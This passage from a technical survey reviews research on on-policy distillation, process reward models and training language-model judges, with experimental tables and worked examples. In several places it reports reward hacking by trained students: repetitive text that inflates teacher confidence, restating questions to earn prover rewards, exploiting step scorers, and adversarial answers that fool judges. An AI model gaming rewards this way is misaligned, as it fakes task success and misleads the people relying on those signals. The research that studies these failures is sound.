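Li, Zuo and colleagues trained the same student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, separately with two teachers. One was JustRL-1.5B, which is that student after reinforcement learning. The other was a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 in the same way as the student, and it scored slightly higher than JustRL. Training with JustRL closed more than 80% of the student's gap to that teacher, but training with the 7B model did not improve the student.

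In another experiment, the roles were reversed and JustRL-1.5B became the student. With its own earlier version as the teacher, it lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7B model as the teacher, it fell to about the same level, although the 7B model had slightly higher scores than the student. Learning from a stronger teacher therefore made the student worse, even though the training data contained no traces written by the teacher. Perhaps the student picked up habits that work well only in a model with the 7B model's capacity.

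To predict when training will succeed, Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how much the teacher's and student's most likely next tokens overlapped. If the models share twelve of their sixteen most likely tokens, the overlap is 75%. During successful training, overlap rose from about 72% to 91%. With the 7B teacher, it hardly changed. Training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on all of the student's most likely tokens.

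Even when overlap is high, the teacher also needs knowledge that the student lacks. In a separate comparison, a teacher with the same training as the student helped little, but it helped much more after additional reinforcement learning.

Training the student to copy the teacher's answers first can raise low overlap. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers from a 4B teacher before starting on-policy distillation. This student began distillation with much higher overlap, trained more smoothly and finished well ahead of one that had skipped the copying. However, it also received far more training in total, which may explain some of its lead.

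In Semi-OPD, a method from Zhao, Fu and colleagues, the student writes all its attempts before training starts. The teacher scores them once, and the student then trains on them, using its current probabilities to calculate the rewards. Semi-OPD did better than ordinary on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of models, and its largest advantages were mostly where overlap was low. The table shows average scores on four contests for two of the pairs.

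| Training | Qwen3-4B (overlap 62.5%) | Nemotron-Cascade-2 (overlap 89.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 67.1 |
| New attempts of up to 16,000 tokens | 44.9 | 74.1 |
| New attempts of up to 4,000 tokens | 52.5 | 74.8 |
| Copying the teacher, then fixed attempts | 52.2 | 73.7 |
| Fixed attempts only | 57.4 | 74.1 |
| Teacher's own score | 62.1 | 74.4 |

Copying first lowered the Qwen student's score by about five points. The two studies probably got conflicting results because Li, Zuo and colleagues used a base model, which may write attempts too poor to learn from, while most of the students in the Nvidia study could already answer questions well. When Zhao, Fu and colleagues tried a base model, it did worse with fixed attempts than with new ones.

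A teacher's score can make a token more or less likely, whereas SFT makes every token of an old answer more likely. This difference may explain why training on fixed attempts succeeded, while Chen and colleagues' students forgot a great deal when they trained on their own old answers with SFT. Fixed attempts written by the student also gave better results than teacher-written traces under the same conditions.

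The student's new attempts can get worse during training. When overlap was low, the student's traces grew longer and contained fewer tokens that the teacher preferred. Students that switched from fixed attempts to new ones fell back to the level that ordinary on-policy distillation had reached from the start. When Liu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B, a finished reasoning model, the student's scores similarly rose at first and then declined. They suggest that Thinking Machines avoided this decline by starting from base models or models that had only been through SFT.

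### Feedback late in a long trace

A teacher gives less reliable advice on text it understands poorly. Liu and colleagues had a 1.5B student begin AIME problems and then asked a 32B teacher to finish them. According to their fitted curve, the teacher solved about 75% of problems when it took over early but only about 41% when it took over very late, with half of the decline occurring by 7,400 tokens. After the student was trained with on-policy distillation, the rate for very late takeovers fell to about 23%.

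Longer openings may come more often from harder problems, which could explain some of the decline. Li, Zuo and colleagues controlled for this by using only traces longer than 16,000 tokens and cutting each one at several points. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points.

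The teacher also becomes less confident as the student's text gets longer. In the extreme case, it would give every possible token the same probability, and the reward would depend only on the student's own probabilities. Judging by the reward formula, the student's least likely tokens would then earn the most, so the student would become more random. Liu and colleagues argue instead that training would reinforce the student's existing habits. Li, Zuo and colleagues' results fit the prediction of increasing randomness. When they allowed traces of up to 15,000 tokens, the student's choices first became more random at the end of its traces, and the randomness spread towards the beginning as training continued.

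Shorter traces are one remedy. Li, Zuo and colleagues got their best results with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that scoring only the first 30% of each trace worked about as well as scoring all of it, while scoring only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. However, Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that with fixed attempts, using only the first quarter of each trace slowed learning and lowered the final score, even with the same total number of tokens. Their fixed attempts were usually shorter than the new ones, so the teacher may still have been able to judge the later parts.

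Liu and colleagues proposed an extra reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident about what comes next. It raised a 7B student's average on six benchmarks from 45.8% to 48.4%. When they made this reward ten times as strong, the student learned to write repetitive text, which made the teacher confident without solving the problem.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

As in SDFT, the teacher can be a copy of the student that has seen the solution. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (ICML 2026) tested this on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering. Average accuracy on three contests fell by up to 17% of its original value. The loss grew with the amount of information hidden from the student and was greatest when the models had room for long traces, which is where they normally gain most.

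The same problem occurred when the teacher was a separate model. Ordinary on-policy distillation improved the students, but showing the teacher the solution reversed the gains. The damage seems to occur where a student stops to reconsider. An ordinary teacher favored the tokens that began a correction, while a teacher that was shown the solution penalized them. After training, the students checked their work, backtracked and expressed doubt less often, even after accounting for their shorter traces.

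Kim, Luo and colleagues found that models similarly expressed less doubt after SFT on traces written with the solution in view. On-policy distillation removes those traces from the training data, but the solution still affects the rewards. Because the teacher has the solution, it has little need for steps like "wait, let me check that", which the student still needs.

According to the ICML paper, students that answer without long reasoning may benefit from a teacher that has seen the solution. Qiu and Agarwal found almost the opposite. In their tests, the students clearly disadvantaged by such a teacher were those without a thinking stage. The two studies used different models and worked solutions, so it isn't safe to assume that either pattern will hold for a new student.

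Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, give a reason to expect such variation. They sampled many continuations from points in a student's trace to estimate which next tokens led to correct answers. They then measured how well the teacher's feedback pointed towards those tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a 0.6B student answering reading questions, feedback from a copy of the student that had seen a correct solution scored 0.047, compared with 0.016 to 0.018 for larger teachers that had not seen one. For a 1.7B student, an 8B teacher did best, at 0.053. All these values are close to zero, so most of the feedback had little to do with getting the right answer. Some of it concerned style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

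### Agreement on failed attempts

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the student's text a high probability, but that text can still be wrong. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, sampled 1,024 attempts at mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had Qwen3-32B score them. About 68% of all tokens both belonged to attempts that ended with a wrong answer and were ones on which the two models roughly agreed.

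That figure is high partly because nearly two thirds of the attempts failed and the failed ones were longer. A fairer test is to calculate from Ma's figures how often the models agreed within the successful attempts and within the failed ones.

| Problems | Student's accuracy | Agreement in correct attempts | Agreement in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 94% | 92% |
| Those the teacher solved four times out of four | 87% | 94% | 93% |

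The teacher agreed with the student almost as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, even on problems the teacher could reliably solve. The amount of agreement therefore gives little indication of whether an attempt will succeed. High agreement in a failed attempt is not surprising, since the attempt may contain only one bad step.

*DiffGate* (2026) found the same for a 1.7B student and an 8B teacher, which disagreed about as much on correct mathematics attempts as on incorrect ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues found a stronger signal with other models. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the correct attempt had the higher average reward about three quarters of the time. This was true of both the 7B teacher that taught the student nothing and the JustRL teacher that taught it a great deal, so being able to rank whole attempts does not make a model a good teacher.

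*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that training can also make a student's correct solution less likely if the teacher would rarely write it. Its method therefore discards attempts where the teacher's score and the final mark conflict. DiffGate uses the teacher only on failed attempts. Armandpour and colleagues' measurements support that choice. The teacher's feedback pointed towards success more in failed attempts than in correct ones, with averages of 0.058 and 0.001 for the 1.7B student on reading questions.

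Knowing that an attempt failed does not show where it failed. Ma compared ordinary on-policy distillation with two variants, one that ignored failed attempts and one that also made correct attempts more likely relative to failed ones. All three reached a validation accuracy between 75% and 77%, and neither variant consistently reduced the share of tokens in failed attempts on which the models agreed.

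All three versions had the same information: how much the models disagreed on each token and whether the final answer was right. On both measures, a sound step before the first mistake can look identical to a useless step long after that mistake. To tell such steps apart, Ma suggests labelling each step as correct or incorrect, letting the teacher continue from different points to see when it can no longer recover, or comparing correct and failed attempts at the same problem to find where they diverge.

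## Experiments with feedback on each step of reasoning

In process supervision, the student writes the solution and someone else grades each step, so the student never has to imitate a step it cannot carry out. The grades are usually used to train a separate step scorer, called a process reward model, which can then grade any number of new solutions. These grades are meant to measure whether a step is right, whereas a teacher's token scores measure how likely the teacher would be to write the same thing.

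### Marking one solution

The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose a student writes:

1. Call the numerator $x$, so the denominator is $3x - 7$.
2. $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$
3. $5x = 2(3x-7)$
4. $5x = 6x - 7$
5. $x = 7$

The first three steps are right. The fourth is wrong because 2 × 7 is 14. The fifth follows from the fourth, so it is unclear what mark it deserves. Labellers often avoid this by stopping at the first error.

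Let $y_t$ be 1 if the labeller marks step $t$ right and 0 if wrong, and let $q_t$ be the scorer's probability that the step is right. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t)\right]$$

If the scorer gives the first four steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, their losses are 0.05, 0.11, 0.05 and 1.61. Nearly all of the total comes from the fourth step, which the scorer accepted even though it was wrong. A labeller can also approve any sound method. By contrast, when a student copied a teacher's way of multiplying 17 by 6, most of the loss came from the choice of method.

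Developers can score a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. The scores of the first four steps here multiply to 0.65. If training lowered the fourth score to 0.10, the product would fall to 0.08. Developers can sample many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, drop weak partial solutions during a search, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Two early experiments

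*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone, using a 70B DeepMind model and grade-school problems from GSM8K. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions alongside reference solutions and marked the first major mistake. When a scorer trained on these marks chose among 96 solutions per problem, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong. A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right did almost as well, with 14.8% wrong.

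Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% of those chosen by the step-trained scorer contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% of those chosen by the outcome-trained scorer, but the raters disagreed too much for this difference to be meaningful. The outcome-trained scorer's predictions matched the step marks better than the outcome labels it was trained on. This may be because, on easy problems, checking the steps is the best way to predict whether the answer is right.

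Uesato and colleagues also count SFT on human solutions as process supervision, because this training covers every step. It worked well in their experiments, reducing the error rate under majority voting from 41.5% to 22.3%. The contest solutions that failed as training data in other experiments were harder and often skipped steps.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems, a GPT-4 base model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model wrote the solutions, and people labelled the steps. In an early phase that supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers could also write their own step if every candidate was wrong. The researchers later dropped this option, partly because solutions that needed such a step often needed constant human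 help.

The resulting scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, choosing among 1,860 attempts at each. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports 72.4% for the outcome-trained scorer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the two scorers' success rates were 72.9% and 63.8%, respectively.

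These two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test with smaller models. The large step scorer replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Step labels produced better scorers than outcome labels at every dataset size. They also found that labels were about 2.6 times as useful when they came from wrong solutions that an existing scorer had rated highly.

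The study shows that step labels help a scorer choose among solutions. It didn't test whether they help a student write better ones, because it never used the scorer to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them with rollouts. A model called the completer continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program calculates the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If seven out of eight continuations from step 3 of the fraction problem reach 14, that step gets 0.875. If the completer corrects the slip in three of eight continuations from step 4, the wrong step still gets 0.375.

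A rollout label therefore measures the completer's chance of success, so it can be wrong about whether the step is correct. The opposite error, marking a correct step as wrong, is also common on hard problems. If the completer has only a 5% chance of finishing from a correct step, all eight continuations will fail about two thirds of the time.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that finds only the first error. The program tests whether the completer can still succeed from the middle of a failed solution, then searches later steps if it can and earlier steps if it cannot. For sixteen steps, this takes four tests instead of sixteen.

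*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, followed by labels from a model asked to judge the steps. Rollout labels gave the worst results despite having the largest dataset. Labels from a judging model are not always reliable, though. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, people who checked 50 traces agreed with 84% of the model's step labels.

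### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose giving each step credit for how much it changes the chance of success. Let $Q_h$ be the chance that a chosen model, the prover, reaches the right answer from the text up to step $h$. The progress made by that step is

$$A_h = Q_h - Q_{h-1}$$

A student trained this way receives a reward for the final answer plus a weighted reward for progress. Unlike a reward for the final answer alone, the combined reward can reinforce a useful step in an attempt that fails.

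The usefulness of progress scores depends heavily on the choice of prover. Using the student itself adds nothing, since reinforcement learning on final answers already credits steps by the student's own chances of reaching the correct answer. A very weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution, so every step gets a progress score near zero. Scores are also near zero with a very strong prover, because it succeeds from almost any point, even after a bad step.

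For example, suppose the student has a 10% chance of solving a problem, which rises to 20% after a good step and falls to 5% after a bad one. Let the prover be the same student with $K$ tries and a perfect way of picking out a right answer. If the student's chance is $Q$, the prover's is $1-(1-Q)^K$.

| Prover's tries | Success before the step (%) | After the good step (%) | After the bad step (%) | Difference between the steps (points) |
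|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 59.0 | 18.5 | 40.5 |
| 32 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 80.6 | 19.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The prover's progress scores distinguish the two steps best when it gets four tries. With 128 tries, it almost always succeeds, so its scores are useless for telling the steps apart.

Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern in searches with a 2B Gemma model, where a prover with four tries worked better than one with two or 32. A 27B student did better with a 9B prover than with a 27B one. In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover worked best for both 2B and 9B students. Accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher than with a learned outcome reward, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The trained student also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

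A prover must also roughly agree with the student about which steps are useful. If a step prepares for a theorem that only the prover can apply, it raises the prover's chance of success without helping the student. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary when it distinguishes well between the student's steps without conflicting too much with the student's own chances of success. Their theory shows that the student improves more when the prover distinguishes steps better, and less when the conflict is greater.

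This helps explain why the teachers that Qiu and Agarwal tested seldom flagged flaws in partial solutions that they could finish correctly. Someone who judges a step by whether they could finish from there will approve too much if they are very good at finishing.

### What the theory adds

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding progress under any prover leaves the best policy unchanged. At first this seems to contradict the importance of choosing the right one. For written solutions, adding up the progress over $H$ steps resolves the conflict:

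$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}(Q_h - Q_{h-1}) = Q_H - Q_0$$

$Q_H$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $Q_0$ is the prover's chance of success before the student writes anything, so it is the same for every attempt at a problem. The total reward therefore ranks complete solutions by their final answers whichever prover is used, and the prover affects only where in the solution the reward is given. With a nearly infallible prover, almost all of the reward comes at the end, which is no more informative than marking the answer. The theorem establishes which policy is best under the reward, while Setlur and colleagues' experiments measured how easily a student finds a good policy.

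Rewarding $Q_h$ itself is riskier. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that maximizes this reward scores below the best policy by at least a third of the maximum score. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, students rewarded with the raw success rates of strong provers learned to restate the question repeatedly without solving it. A strong prover can still succeed after each restatement, so each restatement earns a high reward, but its progress score would be about zero.

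Jia and colleagues' main result favours outcome supervision. They prove that learning from total rewards needs no more data than learning from a reward at every step, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. These factors can still be large, since the data requirement in their bound grows with the cube of the number of steps. The result also requires data that cover the situations a good policy would reach. In text, each situation includes everything written so far, so covering them is nearly the same as covering whole solutions, which is much harder.

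The practical evidence is mixed as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that step scorers usually beat outcome scorers at choosing among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. In one experiment they describe, training on step scores alone collapsed because the student learned to exploit the scorer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) had better results with small models, where step rewards alone raised a measure of successful reasoning from 0.33 to 0.64. But these students' solutions were further from the reference length than those of students rewarded only for outcomes.

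### Unfamiliar traces and undeserved credit

Liu, Xu and colleagues report that a step scorer can perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from what it was trained on. Their survey also cites work on traces from advanced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, where the models' own assessments selected right answers more often than external step scorers did.

One likely reason is that reasoning models correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that the labels in PRM800K stop at the first error. If the student in the fraction problem wrote "wait, 2 × 7 is 14" after step 4, the rest of its solution could be sound, but a score made by multiplying the steps' probabilities could not rise again after the error.

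Gan and colleagues' scorer instead estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Suppose the solution has a 95% chance of being valid after step 3, and step 4 has a 90% chance of breaking it. The chance that it is valid falls to 9.5%. If a later correction has an 80% chance of repairing a broken solution and no chance of breaking a valid one, that chance rises to $0.095 + 0.905 \times 0.8$, or about 82%. The scorer used only a fifth of PRM800K's labelled data, along with outcome labels. On average, it beat a leading step scorer by 5.6% in searches and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

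Step scorers also tend to approve wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of the solutions are correct but 73.1% of the steps are, because a wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first mistake. On PRMBench, which tests how well models judge individual steps, Qwen-PRM-7B approved 95% of the right steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The bias is common but not universal, since GenPRM-7B caught 74% of the wrong steps, though it approved only 52% of the right ones.

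Approving wrong solutions does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a student's solutions are right, and a scorer passes all of them along with a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If a developer samples many solutions and picks one that passed, the chance that it is right approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $\alpha$ at 50%, this is 33%, no matter how many solutions the developer samples. If the scorer instead rejected half of the right solutions but never passed a wrong one, the developer would always get a right answer eventually.

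As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues trained a scorer to compare right and wrong next steps for the same partial solution. They created more comparisons by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong if they came too early. For instance, writing down the root of a quadratic equation before doing the algebra counts as an error even if the root is correct. This penalizes the kind of jump that made expert solutions hard to learn from. The share of wrong steps that the scorer accepted fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of right steps it rejected rose from 4% to 13%.

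A 1.5B student trained with the new scorer reached 42.5% on GSM8K, up from 31.2% with the old one, but its score on olympiad problems fell from 5.0% to 4.0%. Even a scorer trained on steps may rely heavily on signs that the final answer will be right. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tested two step scorers against independent checks of each step and found that the scorers' rewards still mostly depended on whether the final answer was correct.

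### Scorers trained without human step labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a scorer without step labels or known answers. They put a plus sign after each solution step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the error. A program then records the probability a language model gives to each sign. For the wrong solution to the fraction problem, three pluses and a minus should score higher than five pluses if the model can detect the error.

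The model reads several marked solutions together, since earlier examples can help it judge later ones, and gives them a joint score. The researchers then train a new scorer to find the error positions with the highest joint score. At first, the model could give a very high score when every solution was marked with an error at the same position, regardless of where the real errors were, so the researchers had to add a correction.

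The trained scorer was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first errors than the same language model judging each solution separately. When scorers were used to provide rewards, students quickly learned to exploit one trained on human labels, but they exploited the unsupervised one less often and usually less severely. However, the method depends on judgements that the language model can already make, so training would probably not correct a mistake that the model consistently accepts.

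*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a scorer to locate faulty steps using only one label per solution. On a test covering many subjects, this scorer achieved 46.0 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, compared with 49.5 for a scorer trained on every step label. But each single label came from checking whether any step was marked wrong, so the experiment still depended on step labels. Checking final answers instead would be easier, but it would miss bad reasoning that reached the right result.

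*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer for proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The labels then depend less on anyone's opinion, provided that the formal version of each proof matches the meaning of the written one.

### What a labeller needs to know

Labellers can often check a step that they couldn't have thought of themselves. In the problem about number bases, the key step was to rewrite $9b+7$ as $9(b+7)-56$. A labeller who would never have thought of subtracting 56 can still verify the step with algebra, by multiplying out the new expression to get $9b+63-56$, which equals $9b+7$.

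Judging whether the step is useful requires more than checking that it is correct. To see why the 56 matters, a labeller has to realize that $b+7$ must divide it. Lightman and colleagues asked for a positive label only if a step was correct, was easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A correct step that made no progress was neutral. Uesato and colleagues also counted a step as a major mistake if the student would have to undo it to reach the solution. A labeller may be unable to tell this without knowing a solution.

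Uesato and colleagues gave their labellers full reference solutions, while Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only final answers, because a full solution might have biased them towards one method. Lightman and colleagues also tested applicants on 30 solutions and accepted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Neither study shows how well people label solutions without being given the answer.

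In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of problems that need several software tools, annotators who marked a step wrong also had to correct it before the model could continue. Each correction provides an example of a good step as well as a label, but this limits the work to people who can write a correct step themselves.

The size of a step also affects how easily a labeller can check it. A labeller can check a line of algebra directly, but a line such as "by a standard argument, the sequence converges" may leave out a page of work. A labeller who cannot reconstruct that page has to trust the line, reject it or ask for more detail. Asking for more detail makes it possible to use less expert labellers, as long as the student can supply steps small enough for them to check.

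## Experiments on training models to judge and criticise

Unlike a process reward model, which only scores each step, a generative reward model writes out its reasons. It reads a question and usually two candidate answers, writes a critique comparing them, and then gives a verdict on which is better. Developers use these judges to choose among answers, or to supply rewards on tasks that no program can mark. They can train a judge to copy critiques from a stronger model or a person, or let it write its own critiques and reward those that end in the right verdict.

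A correct verdict is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct numerical answer, because a judge has only two options. A judge that reasons soundly about 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be luck. Filtering or rewarding critiques by verdict alone therefore also reinforces critiques whose verdicts were correct by chance.

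### Copying critiques or rewarding verdicts

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used reinforcement learning to train models as judges. The models learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the answers they were judging. They outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some tests, the larger DeepSeek-R1. But those two models differ from the J1 judges in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

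Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made a closer comparison. They trained SFT judges to copy 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers and explained their judgements. Another group of judges wrote their own critiques for the same 12,000 pairs, and were rewarded for correct verdicts and for agreeing with the human critiques. Two further groups also trained on 48,000 pairs that had only verdict labels. The table gives accuracy on new HelpSteer3 pairs, which resemble the training data, and average accuracy on six other tests, which include creative writing and instruction-following.

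| Training | Qwen 4B, HelpSteer3 | Qwen 4B, other tests | Gemma 12B, HelpSteer3 | Gemma 12B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 61.4 | 71.3 | 61.7 |
| SFT on 12,000 human critiques | 72.2 | 59.6 | 74.3 | 63.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same 12,000 pairs | 74.5 | 64.4 | 74.9 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on 60,000 verdicts | 75.2 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| EnGRICH, 60,000 pairs | 77.1 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 69.1 |

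Copying left the Qwen judge no better on HelpSteer3 and nearly two points worse on the other tests. Its RewardBench 2 score fell from 52.3% to 46.2%. The Gemma judge improved on both measures, perhaps because it is larger, though it also comes from a different model family. Reinforcement learning on the same pairs beat copying in all four columns. The judges with 60,000 pairs had also trained on data resembling some of the other tests, so those tests were not entirely new to them.

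Models trained by other methods can also improve on familiar tests while getting worse at other tasks. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested RISE-Judge, an earlier 7B judge trained partly on preferences between judgements. It scored 88.2% on RewardBench, up from 79.7% for the model it started from. But on their broader test, JudgerBenchV2, it scored 46.1, down from 57.1, and its score for following instructions fell from 73.2% to 44.2%.

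Their own 7B judge improved on both judging tests and kept its ability to follow instructions. It was trained to copy a 72B model's judgements after those with wrong verdicts were removed, but its training also included varied prompts, general instruction data and an extra loss on the verdict. Copying a stronger judge can therefore work well as part of a broader recipe. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts for JudgerBenchV2, so a high score on it means agreement with those models.

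Reinforcement learning does not always do better either. De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained an 8B Llama model to judge biomedical answers. They made pairs of answers by altering ones whose quality a program could calculate. In one pair, the answers to a kidney-function problem differed only in the patient's adjusted weight, 52.35 kg or 52.7 kg, and the judge had to prefer the one with 52.35 kg.

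Reinforcement learning alone left this judge six percentage points below the untrained model. When the judge was first trained to imitate about 48,000 judgements from Claude Opus 4.6 and then trained with reinforcement learning, it reached 81% accuracy, the best of the four versions. Most of the gain came on calculations and on extracting details of clinical trials, where accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so these figures measure accuracy on a familiar kind of task. The study also used only one base model, with reinforcement learning settings taken from J1.

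*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides further evidence for copying. In its synthetic experiments, a strong model served as the gold-standard judge, and training an effective reasoning judge required access to that model's reasoning. Models trained against the new judge also scored well with the gold-standard judge, but they did so by learning to write adversarial answers, so copying the stronger judge's reasoning did not protect the new judge from flaws the two shared. The adversarial answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common test of chat models.

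### Training on disproofs alone

A critic must recognize sound work as well as find faults, but a dataset of only faulty work has no examples of sound work. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, tested an extreme case. They removed one assumption from each of a set of undergraduate theorems and kept the resulting claims that appeared false. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote counterexamples and, for each claim, a program that could check any proposed counterexample.

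The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 of these disproofs with SFT. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 other claims, with rewards from the checking programs. They tested it on 201 new false claims and 347 true theorems. Under the training prompt, the right response to a true theorem was "NONE". In a second prompt, they asked the model directly whether the theorem was true or false.

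| Training | False claims disproved (%) | True theorems recognized, training prompt (%) | True theorems recognized, direct question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 | 36 |
| SFT on disproofs | 35 | 0 | 21 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with partial credit | 50 | 34 | 73 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning without partial credit | 50 | 65 | 84 |

After SFT, the model's disproofs barely improved, and it stopped recognizing true theorems under the training prompt. When asked directly, it called 70% of them false. It tried to disprove a true theorem about limits of continuous functions with the sequence $x^n$, a standard example of continuous functions with a discontinuous limit. That sequence violates the theorem's convergence assumption, so it isn't a counterexample. The score for recognizing true theorems under the training prompt fell to zero in all four Qwen runs, and it also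 collapsed in a Gemma model.

The untrained model was probably better at this than its scores in the table indicate. On the direct question, it ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems and called only 2.6% false. A looser scoring rule, which accepted the last "true" or "false" in an unfinished answer, raised its score under the training prompt from 27% to 86%. Under that rule, the SFT model still scored zero, but the model trained with reinforcement learning scored only 69%. The collapse after SFT therefore holds under both rules, but whether reinforcement learning took the model beyond its original ability depends on the scoring.

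Much of the collapse comes from the one-sided data. Every SFT example contained a counterexample, so a model could minimize its loss without learning when to write "NONE". After SFT, it never wrote "NONE" on the false claims either. It had learned what a counterexample looks like, but not to check that it had found one. In 31% of its attempts on the false claims, up from 1% before SFT, it produced an object that met the remaining assumptions but did not break the conclusion.

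The claims used for reinforcement learning were just as one-sided, so the reward must explain the recovery. Partial credit encouraged guessing because a wrong counterexample could earn 0.35, while "NONE" earned −0.20. Without partial credit, both earned zero, so the model could stop guessing without losing reward, and it disproved just as many claims. The drawback was that it wrote "NONE" for 10% of the false claims, compared with 2% with partial credit.

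Zouak and colleagues did not try SFT on a mixture of disproofs and true theorems. They argue that adding true theorems would remove the effect they wanted to study. If so, the experiment shows the danger of imitating one-sided data rather than a problem with imitation in general.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Even a judge trained on both good and bad answers can learn poor reasons for its verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first, but its stated reason is better structure, and it describes both answers as factually correct. According to the human critique, the second contains historical errors.

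To measure how often this happens, they had a model extract the main arguments from the judge's critique and from a human critique of the same pair. They compared the two lists using F1, which falls both when the judge misses the human's points and when it adds points the human did not make. They counted a critique as flawed if its F1 was 0.5 or lower. On HelpSteer3, critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1, a judge trained with reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, right answers very rarely came with invalid solutions.

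Comparing a critique with a human one seems to work better than asking a model whether the critique is sound. On 49 critiques the researchers labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 92% of the time when it compared main arguments, and 73% when it judged the critique directly. For the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the figures were 86% and 49%. The sample is small, and a critique may be right about something the human did not mention.

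Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore measure critiques without a human reference. Their method, DeCert, breaks each critique into claims and scores it on three questions:

- **Soundness:** does the evidence support each claim, and does each conclusion follow from earlier claims?
- **Coverage:** does the critique address the important differences between the answers? A separate model lists these without seeing the critique.
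- **Decision support:** do the verified claims justify the verdict?

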